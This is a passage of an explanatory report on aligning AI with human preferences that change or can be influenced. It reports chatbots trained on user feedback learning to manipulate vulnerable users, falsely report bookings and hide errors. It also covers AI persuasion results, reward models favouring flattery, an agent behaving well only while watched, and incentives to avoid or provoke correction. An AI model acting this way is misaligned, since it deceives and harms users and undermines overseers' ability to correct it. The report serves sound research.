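Two of the settings are closer to Yudkowsky's problem. In one, users were undecided about whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a good experience, and they then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the harmful consequences, and far more users went ahead. In the other, users asked for a booking and the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to cast doubt on the trip,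 for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Casting doubt on the trip is a small version of making the programmer want iron. The chatbot could not supply what the user wanted, so it did better by getting the user to stop wanting it. When Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings, which was the cruder method, but it still had an incentive to manipulate users and steered them away from booking instead.

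The chatbot also learned whom to manipulate. Only 2 per cent of the simulated users in the therapy setting were vulnerable, described for example as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot encouraged these users in harmful behaviour and gave the others sound advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Adding safety examples, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm.

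These results come from small models that are now two years old, and from simulated users. The researchers call the smoking setting unrealistic because it assumes that people who do the harmful thing enjoy it. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, where more manipulation would be expected in theory, but training became too unstable to show an increase. The learned behaviour fits a goal of getting a thumbs up as well as it fits a goal of serving users' later preferences. But a chatbot that falsely reports a booking satisfies neither a user's initial preference for a trip nor their later one, so the goal of getting a thumbs up better explains at least that behaviour.

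### What current systems can do to people's opinions

Manipulation would be a minor worry if AI systems were bad at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive models are, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. People rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

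In the first study, people who talked to the AI moved about 13 points towards the proposal compared with the control group. Elite competitive debaters, who had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours on average, moved people 8.3 points. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. In a separate study with real money, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children.

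The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. When the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters coached to compete with it. A developer could impose the same limit on a deployed system, but the coached debaters still moved people by 9.7 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI to persuade, so their experiments measure its ability to persuade, not its inclination to. The experiments still make the case in the last row of the table at the start of this section realistic, at least for opinions about policy, because a system that serves people's final preferences could often change those preferences in about 15 minutes.

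*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that systems that adapt to individual users might gradually shift users' preferences in commercially or politically useful directions while appearing to serve them, which it calls "preference laundering". The paper gives no experimental evidence for this. The evidence that personal tailoring makes AI more persuasive is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that one group of researchers found tailored messages significantly more persuasive, while another found that tailoring had only small effects and facts mattered much more.

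### Ratings are not preferences either

On both readings, a trained system serves somebody's preferences. It may instead serve the signal its developers used to represent those preferences, and recent work shows how far the two can diverge.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data on 1,396 people who said how much they valued seven qualities in an AI's answers and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Features that nobody had asked about, such as length, formatting and the wording of refusals, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as textual measures of the seven qualities. Information about the person improved predictions of their choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of people in general. A system trained on these ratings would learn something about what people reward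 but very little about the priorities they state.

Developers usually train a model to predict human judgements and use its predictions as the reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined features such as flattery, padding and vagueness. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the predictive models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to favour what people mildly disliked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

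The rigid reading is also ambiguous when a user's statements conflict with her ratings. Suppose she says she wants short answers but rates long ones higher. Both facts hold before any system has influenced her, so fixing the time does not settle whether her "preferences at the start" are the ones she states or the ones her ratings imply.

### A test of behaviour

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly separates the two readings, but the components for one exist. The design below is original to this report.

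A woman asks an AI assistant to book her a week by the sea. The coast is nearly full, but the city has plenty of rooms. Before the assistant says anything, a researcher records her wish, tells her how many rooms are free in each place, and asks whether she still wants the sea. She does. Since she already knows about the shortage, the assistant no longer has the most innocent reason to talk her out of going to the sea, which is to inform her of it.

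The researcher runs the conversation with many different people and assigns them at random to four versions:

1. *A full coast.* The assistant can talk to her before it has to book, and the city would be easier.
2. *An empty coast.* Everything is the same except that both places have plenty of rooms. An assistant that recommends the city equally often in both versions may just have a habit of recommending cities. If it does so more when the coast is full, it is probably seeking the change because the change makes its task easier.
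3. *A friend's influence.* Before the booking, a friend persuades her that she would prefer the city. The assistant knows this and had no part in it.
4. *The assistant's own influence.* The researcher writes persuasive messages into the assistant's side of the conversation, and she changes her mind because of them.

In the last two versions, one room then comes free in each place while she is out of reach, and the assistant must take one immediately. Without this step, an assistant that booked the city might only be obeying her latest instruction. The three goals predict different results:

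| The assistant's goal | Recommends the city more when the coast is full? | Books after the friend's influence | Books after its own influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she wanted at the start | No | Sea | Sea |
| What she wants at the end | Yes | City | City |
| What she would have wanted without the assistant | No | City | Sea |

The researcher also has to measure whether her preference really changed. The researcher could use the method from *PRISM-X* (2026), which showed 530 people the instructions for an ideal AI that they had written in an earlier study, asked whether these still represented their preferences, and let them edit the instructions until they did. A control group that talks to the assistant about something unrelated, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, would show how much people change their answers anyway.

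The test needs many participants, including vulnerable ones. If an assistant manipulates only the 2 per cent of people who are easiest to sway, a researcher needs 149 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and many more to detect a difference between versions. Recruiting or simulating people with the relevant traits is more efficient if the researcher guesses the traits correctly. Since Williams and colleagues' chatbot passed general tests while harming a minority, the researcher should also look at the kinds of conversation the developer trained the system on.

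### What a pass leaves open

Suppose the assistant never pushes the city and books the sea every time. It could be serving what she wanted at the start, or it could be serving a score that the developer computed from a model of her original wishes. The two goals would lead to different behavior only where the model is wrong or the assistant can deceive whoever gives the score.

A researcher can add a version in which the booking fails and the user rates the assistant before she can find out. An assistant that aims to fulfil her wish will tell her about the failure, while one that aims for a high rating has a reason to hide it, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did. But an assistant that reports the failure might be pursuing some other signal that rewards honesty about bookings. Each added version rules out particular alternative readings, but not the ones nobody has thought of.

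The assistant might also pass because it failed to find a way to change her mind, or because her objections were too firm. Hackenburg and colleagues' results make the first explanation less plausible for current models than it was for earlier ones. A researcher can check by telling the same assistant to persuade people in the same setting. If it succeeds when told to and doesn't try otherwise, lack of ability doesn't explain why it passed.

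More troublingly, the assistant might recognise the test. *Risks from Learned Optimization* illustrates this with a robot that runs through a small grid five times. Its developers want it to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B, and they will correct it if it goes to B in either of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, it is corrected and reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. A robot that understood this would look perfectly trained for the first two runs. Likewise, an assistant that serves people's final preferences could book the sea whenever it suspected that a researcher was watching.

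The assistant's written reasoning is only limited evidence of which reading it has learned. Williams and colleagues gave a chatbot trained on user feedback a private space to reason before answering. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so. It also often wrote that it was willing to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own good. The researchers draw no firm conclusion, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answers.

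Finally, a test confined to one conversation cannot tell an assistant that serves what she wanted when they first met from one that serves what she wanted when today's conversation began. In a first conversation these are the same, so both assistants book a trip to the sea. The researcher has to bring her back several times, let the assistant remember her, and compare its choices with the record of what she wanted before the first conversation. If its bookings shift towards the city over the weeks, the researcher must then find out how much of the change in her preferences the assistant caused.

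## Deciding how the goal may follow people who change their minds

A person may also change her mind without the assistant's influence. Suppose the woman who wanted a week by the sea talks to her sister and decides she would rather see museums. An assistant whose goal refers to what she wanted when they first met will keep booking trips to the sea. The fixed reference protects her from a persuasive assistant, but it also prevents the assistant from following changes of mind it didn't cause. And if the designer recorded the wrong wish, or recorded it while she was ill or badly informed, the system will serve that wish indefinitely.

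*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* opens with a harder case. Alice has health problems, so she tells her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. Two women could have this same history for different reasons. The first thought it over and decided she would rather enjoy her meals and accept the risk. The second no longer minds what she eats because her assistant learned to soothe her worries, which left her more satisfied than being encouraged to eat well. Both sincerely make the same request. An assistant whose goal is fixed to Alice's first instruction would refuse both women, while one whose goal refers to what she wants now would serve both, and so would be rewarded for the soothing.

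The designer can't settle this by counting how often people change their minds honestly, because that count comes from a world where the system had nothing to gain from changing anyone's mind. Once the system has something to gain, more of the changes will come from manipulation. A goal that follows people may therefore be the worse policy even if ninety changes in a hundred were honest when the designer counted.

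The designer needs to separate legitimate changes of mind from illegitimate ones, and accepting only the changes that the system did not cause is also a poor way to do this. If the assistant changed Alice's mind by accurately explaining a new medical finding, that rule would reject the change, though few people would call it manipulation. The rule would also accept a change caused by an advertising campaign without any help from the assistant, which Alice may later resent.

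### Three ways of counting people

A similar problem arises when the set of people changes. *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (Wei Dai, 2010) discusses an AI built on preference utilitarianism, roughly the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Dai starts from a question someone asked on a utilitarian forum in 2007: wouldn't it be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe?

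Suppose first that the AI adds up the satisfaction of everyone who ever exists in a given history of the world. Wei Dai points out that it might kill everyone now alive and create people who are easier to satisfy. For example, suppose ten people want X, and the AI can give each of them a satisfaction of 2, for a total of 20. If it kills them, each has a satisfaction of −50 with that history, for a total of −500. If it then creates a thousand people who want iron and gives each a satisfaction of 6, they add 6,000, which brings the total to 5,500. The dead still count because they existed in that history, but the AI can create enough new people to outweigh them.

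Wei Dai's second version counts only the people who exist when the AI makes its decision. Creating new people now adds nothing, so the AI has no reason to replace anyone. But the AI makes decisions over many years, and different people will be alive for later ones. Suppose a project takes two generations and finishing it is worth 20 to the people alive today. Their grandchildren will want something else, so the AI will abandon the project halfway, which is worth 0 to today's people. By the preferences of today's people, the AI does better to rewrite itself now so that it never stops counting them.

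The rewritten AI counts only the people who existed when it rewrote itself. It has no reason to change its goal again, so this third version is stable. Wei Dai worries that the moment is arbitrary. He asks whether the preferences of whoever happened to be alive then should shape the whole future of the universe, and thinks few utilitarians would want this.

One commenter argued that a goal fixed to today's preferences would still take future people into account, because many people alive today care about them. That is a fair point, but such a goal would give future people only as much weight as present people give them. Wei Dai considers counting everyone who could exist, an approach he associates with the economist Robin Hanson. Another commenter replied that if every logically possible utility function had equal weight, they would cancel out, since each function has an opposite. Unequal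 weights would avoid this, but someone would have to choose them.

The sequence also applies to one person's successive selves. A third commenter described a friend who had been addicted to heroin. The friend realised that he was failing out of school and wasting away, but none of it mattered to him while he had the drug. A goal that includes every self he will ever have rewards the AI for creating many contented ones. A goal that includes only his present self at each decision gives the AI a reason to stop him from changing, which would be disastrous in the worst month of his addiction. A goal that is fixed to his self on one chosen date is stable, but how well it serves him depends almost entirely on the date.

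### What "current" refers to

The step from the second version to the third relies on the claim that the AI maximises its "current utility function". A commenter objected that this phrase is ambiguous when the function depends on time. It could mean the function with today's date filled in, which counts today's people, or the whole rule, which takes any date and counts the people alive then. The commenter thought that only a badly programmed AI would exchange one for the other.

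In the two-generation example, an AI that follows the whole rule judges the finished project by the wishes of the people alive when it is finished. They don't want it, so the AI gains nothing by committing itself to the project and does not change its goal. The commenter is right about that, but does not mention that under this reading the AI can gain by arranging for people to be easy to please, because it judges each year's results by the wishes of the people alive that year. This is the same real-time reward that favoured converting Bob to conspiracy theories, applied to successive generations instead of one man's successive states of mind.

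So if a designer writes "the preferences of the people at the time" and fills in today's date, the AI has a reason to keep its goal from following anyone. If the designer leaves the date open, the AI has a reason to change or replace the people it will follow. The agent described earlier has neither reason. It mistakenly plans as though its present goal will guide all its later actions, so it expects the project to continue whatever happens.

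### Letting people correct the goal

A designer who can't choose the right rule in advance may want people to be able to correct it later. But a process that people can modify while it runs is, as Armstrong and colleagues warn, almost certain to be riggable. They don't prove this, but the definition shows why. Suppose the system starts with the reward function $R$, and people replace it with $R'$ with probability $c$. The expected reward function is

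$$(1-c)R+cR'$$

If $R$ and $R'$ differ, the process is unriggable only when $c$ is the same for every policy. Almost anything the system does around people will affect $c$, including explaining itself well, hiding a failure or locking a door.

The designer wouldn't want $c$ to be constant anyway. Corrections are useful because people make them more often when the system behaves badly. If the chance of a correction didn't depend on the system's behaviour, the designer might as well make corrections at random.

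The system can have an incentive either to avoid correction or to provoke it. Suppose its expected value is 20 if it keeps $R$ and 5 if people give it $R'$, which is harder to satisfy. With an even chance of correction, its expected value is 12.5. Reducing that chance to 10 per cent raises the expected value to 18.5, so the system does better to avoid correction. If $R'$ were worth 60 instead, the system would do better to misbehave until somebody corrected it.

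An uninfluenceable process can still learn from corrections by treating them as evidence of a fact that was already settled. If Yudkowsky's programmer says, "When I asked for X, I meant the pure kind", the system learns something about what he wanted at noon on the first day. But if he says that he has changed his mind, the system learns little about what he wanted at noon, and it carries on as before. He also can't use an ordinary correction to fix the rule the system uses to interpret corrections, so the designer has to get that rule and its definitions right in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think that this could require solving the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect symbols to the things they stand for.

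That is a serious drawback for anyone who expects to make mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalls facing the same conflict when he first asked what would happen if the programmers got the goal wrong. An AI that maximises a constant utility function will not let anyone tamper with that function. He wanted a utility function that people could correct and that would stay correctable when the AI rewrote its own code. He complained that other proposals for AI morality had no emergency exit.

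Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could be "almost unriggable" and easier to modify. Whether "almost" is enough depends on the stakes as well as the learning process. In the example above, $R$ is worth 15 more than $R'$, so reducing the chance of correction by one percentage point gains the system 0.15. If the difference were 15 million, the same reduction would gain it 150,000, which could make a lot of manipulation worthwhile.

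### Fixing the reference again at set dates

The simplest compromise is to update the goal on a schedule. For example, every New Year's Day the goal could be reset to refer to what the programmer wants that morning. The system would then act on an honest change of mind within a year, and the designer would have a regular chance to correct a mistake.

The problem arises in December. As before, X is worth 20 to the programmer while he weakly wants it, and iron is worth 60 if he craves it and nothing if he doesn't. The AI's gain from influencing him before the date depends on how it values the following year.

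| How the AI values next year | What it can gain in December |
|---|---|
| By what he wants now | 20, by stopping him from turning to iron for his own reasons |
| By what he will want then | 40, by making him crave iron when he would have stayed with X |
| As though the update will never happen | Nothing in either case |

The first two rows repeat the two readings of "current". The last row is clearly the best design, but an AI built this way still has the reasons to influence people that remain under any fixed goal. Each update will also incorporate the effects of any influence that has already worked, as it would with Bob.

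Updating by date treats the two Alices the same. Neither gets her fast food on New Year's Eve, and both get it the next day. The designer could add a quiet period before the date in which the assistant doesn't discuss food. The effects of a single conversation might fade in that time, but the effects of months of soothing could easily last longer.

### Referring to the outcome of people's reflection

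In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky proposed a goal that refers to what people would want after a process of growth. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Fred would have asked for box B if he had known, and Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred already wants box B.

Yudkowsky applies the same idea to values. The AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had grown up further together. Where their answers agree strongly enough, the AI acts on them. He wanted this to allow for moral progress. He recalls that black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus within living memory, and he expects some practices that seem normal today to look as bad in the future. The AI would try to predict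 which practices people will later condemn and change the rules before they do.

This referent can differ from anything people want today, but drugging them tomorrow doesn't change it, as long as the extrapolation starts from the people as they were before the drug. It is also one way to specify the "fixed" question of *Morality as Fixed Computation*, which still allows people's values to grow. A designer could fix the starting point and the rule for extrapolating from it, and leave the answer to be discovered.

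But in the 2004 proposal, when humanity's course is unpredictable, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open and wait for people to decide. He says that their extrapolated volition may change as they make more decisions. An AI that is waiting for a decision can influence it. Yudkowsky was aware of a related circularity, that the AI's actions would strongly shape the future it was trying to extrapolate, and he was still working out how to prevent an infinite recursion. He presented the proposal as provisional and said he might scrap it within a year.

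The proposal tries to separate good changes of mind from bad ones, but it needs a rule for doing so before it starts. Yudkowsky jokes that someone could imagine Fred replaced with a potted plant and decode its waving leaves. Fred would object, so that is not a reasonable extrapolation of Fred. A reasonable rule would allow him to learn facts, think for longer and talk to other people, but exclude drugs and flattery. If the second Alice knew what her diet was doing to her, she would probably want her old instruction back, so such a rule could detect the effect of the soothing.

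The programmers have to choose that rule. Yudkowsky argues that they need only a satisfactory first version, because the extrapolated people can then rewrite it. He concedes that nobody can start from nothing, and that different first versions might lead to different final ones, each consistent by its own standards, or might all converge. This seems the most serious objection to the proposal, because if the results differ, the extrapolated people's approval can't show that the programmers chose well. People extrapolated by a bad rule might approve of it.

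In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that a system can aim at informed preferences, meaning what someone would want with better information or more thought, and that this handles cases like Fred's. But they point out that some people change their values without becoming better informed. Someone may practise an art form to learn to appreciate it, drift away from an old ambition, or adapt to an oppressive situation. The later preferences are no more rational than the earlier ones. The first Alice may know no more about her health than she did before, so the system could not use better information to decide which of her wishes to serve.

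When people's extrapolated wishes become too unpredictable or contradictory, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop guessing and either leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut itself down in an orderly way. This caution is sensible, but it means someone has to decide about Alice without the AI.

### Allowing only what every self endorses

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* offers a criterion that avoids choosing between selves. It calls a policy $\pi$ *unambiguously desirable* if

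$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\;\geq\;E_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

As before, $\theta$ is a state of mind and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy. A policy passes if it does at least as well as inaction by the standards of every state of mind, each applied to the whole course of events. The designer then picks a passing policy that no other passing policy improves on for one state of mind without doing worse for another. The paper calls the combined objective ParetoUD.

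Unlike a ban on influence, this permits teaching and therapy, which are meant to change people. Suppose a tutor could give someone piano lessons, and that person's possible selves score the results as follows (the numbers are invented).

| State of mind | Lessons | No lessons |
|---|---|---|
| The beginner | 3 | 0 |
| The pianist she would become | 8 | 1 |
| A self who has come to hate music | −2 | 0 |

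The lessons pass if only the first two states are possible, even though they will change what she enjoys, but they fail if the third is possible too. Doing nothing is the only policy that passes for Bob, because his natural self dislikes every conspiracy theory. Neither Alice gets her fast food, because the self who gave the original instruction objects.

The third pianist has a veto even if no sensible tutor would ever produce her, because the paper includes every state of mind that the person would reach under *some* policy, and a cruel tutor could have taught her to hate music. Oddly, a system that is better at changing people faces more vetoes, because it could produce more states of mind. A very persuasive system might have to remain silent because of states of mind it could produce but never would.

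A designer could deny the veto to selves that only manipulation would produce. That would permit many more lessons, but it requires the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate change that the criterion was meant to avoid. The paper acknowledges the main drawback, that inaction may be the only policy to pass, and suggests that people should then consider whether to build the system at all.

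A reply from 2026, *Constructive Alignment*, objects that because inaction always passes, the criterion is likely to recommend it in most real situations and makes alignment trivial. Inaction does always pass, since no policy can be worse than itself. But the conclusion goes too far, because ParetoUD selects inaction only when no passing policy is better for anyone, and with two possible pianists it selects the lessons. Neither paper investigates how often real people resemble the pianists and how often they resemble Bob.

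The criterion can also be too permissive. It allows a lie that would leave every possible self better off by that self's own scores, unless those scores include a dislike of being deceived.

### Giving up preferences as the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are the wrong target. They consider adding up the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, but it is unclear how much weight each self deserves, and this approach leaves out the unity of a person's life. They propose instead that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. It should still learn what its user prefers, but use those preferences as information about how to help rather than try to maximise them.

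A good assistant, on their account, stays uncertain about what someone values and doesn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It respects the person's autonomy and helps them make an informed decision. It may put the person's values ahead of an immediate request. It could remind Alice of her first instruction, ask what has changed and then respect an informed answer. This seems much closer to how a decent friend would behave than anything the formulas above would produce.

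The proposal also partly resembles current practice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that developers who train chatbots on human feedback already ask annotators whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than what they want for themselves. They suggest training assistants on people's judgements about good assistance, with standards that everyone affected has negotiated.

But the distinction between good and bad influence is part of the standard. The assistant is supposed to let people's values change in "normatively acceptable" ways while avoiding manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say it is not obvious how to tell acceptable changes from others. They leave the standards for society to decide. That may be right, but the designer still has to specify *when* society decides. "The standards of a good assistant" could mean the standards people agreed on at a certain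 date or whatever standards they hold at the time, and a system that talks to millions of people can shift their current standards. An assistant that doesn't maximise anything over the long term would have less reason to do so, which is part of why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to move away from maximising. But developers would still train it to earn good judgements from people it can influence.

*Constructive Alignment* keeps preferences in the picture but gives up on satisfying them as they stand at any one time. It treats a person's preferences as a path through time and asks what kind of path a system may help to produce. The system still tries to improve the person's well-being, but only within five constraints:

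- it must not create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values;
- the person must broadly endorse the course of events at the end;
- the system may change the person's preferences only so far and so fast;
- it must not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate;
- when it is unsure what the person wants, it should favour keeping their options open.

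These constraints do treat the two Alices differently. The first would have changed her mind anyway, so the system doesn't count as having influenced her decision. The second changed her mind because the assistant soothed her, and if she now underestimates the danger to her health, the assistant has also broken the rule about beliefs. That rule is the clearest attempt in any of these proposals to distinguish changes by how they happen. But it covers only factual errors, so an assistant might satisfy it by mentioning only the facts in favour of fast food.

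The limit on influence compares the system's policy $\pi$ with a baseline policy $\pi_0$. At each time it measures

$$d\big(E_\pi[\theta_t],\,E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

which is the distance between the person's expected preferences under the two policies. No single distance may exceed one limit, and their sum may not exceed another. A distance measures how far someone has moved and not why, so an honest explanation that changes Alice's mind uses up as much of the allowance as flattery that changes it equally.

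Because the formula compares averages, it can also miss influence altogether. Suppose a user's view is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the system always reverses it. The average is 0 with or without the system, so the distance is 0. The same cancellation let the chess agent reverse its reward without rigging the learning process. Comparing each person's view with and without the system would reveal the reversal, but individual counterfactuals are hard to estimate.

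Requiring that people endorse the outcome has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob will endorse his conversion once he has been converted. The limit on influence is supposed to prevent the conversion, but a push small enough to stay within the limit may convert someone who was already undecided.

*Constructive Alignment* leaves the size of the limits, the measure of distance and the choice of baseline to later work. It acknowledges that people must still decide which changes count as improvements, and it says that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when someone's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence. A limit on how far a system may move the commenter's friend from his existing course would restrict treatment as much as manipulation.
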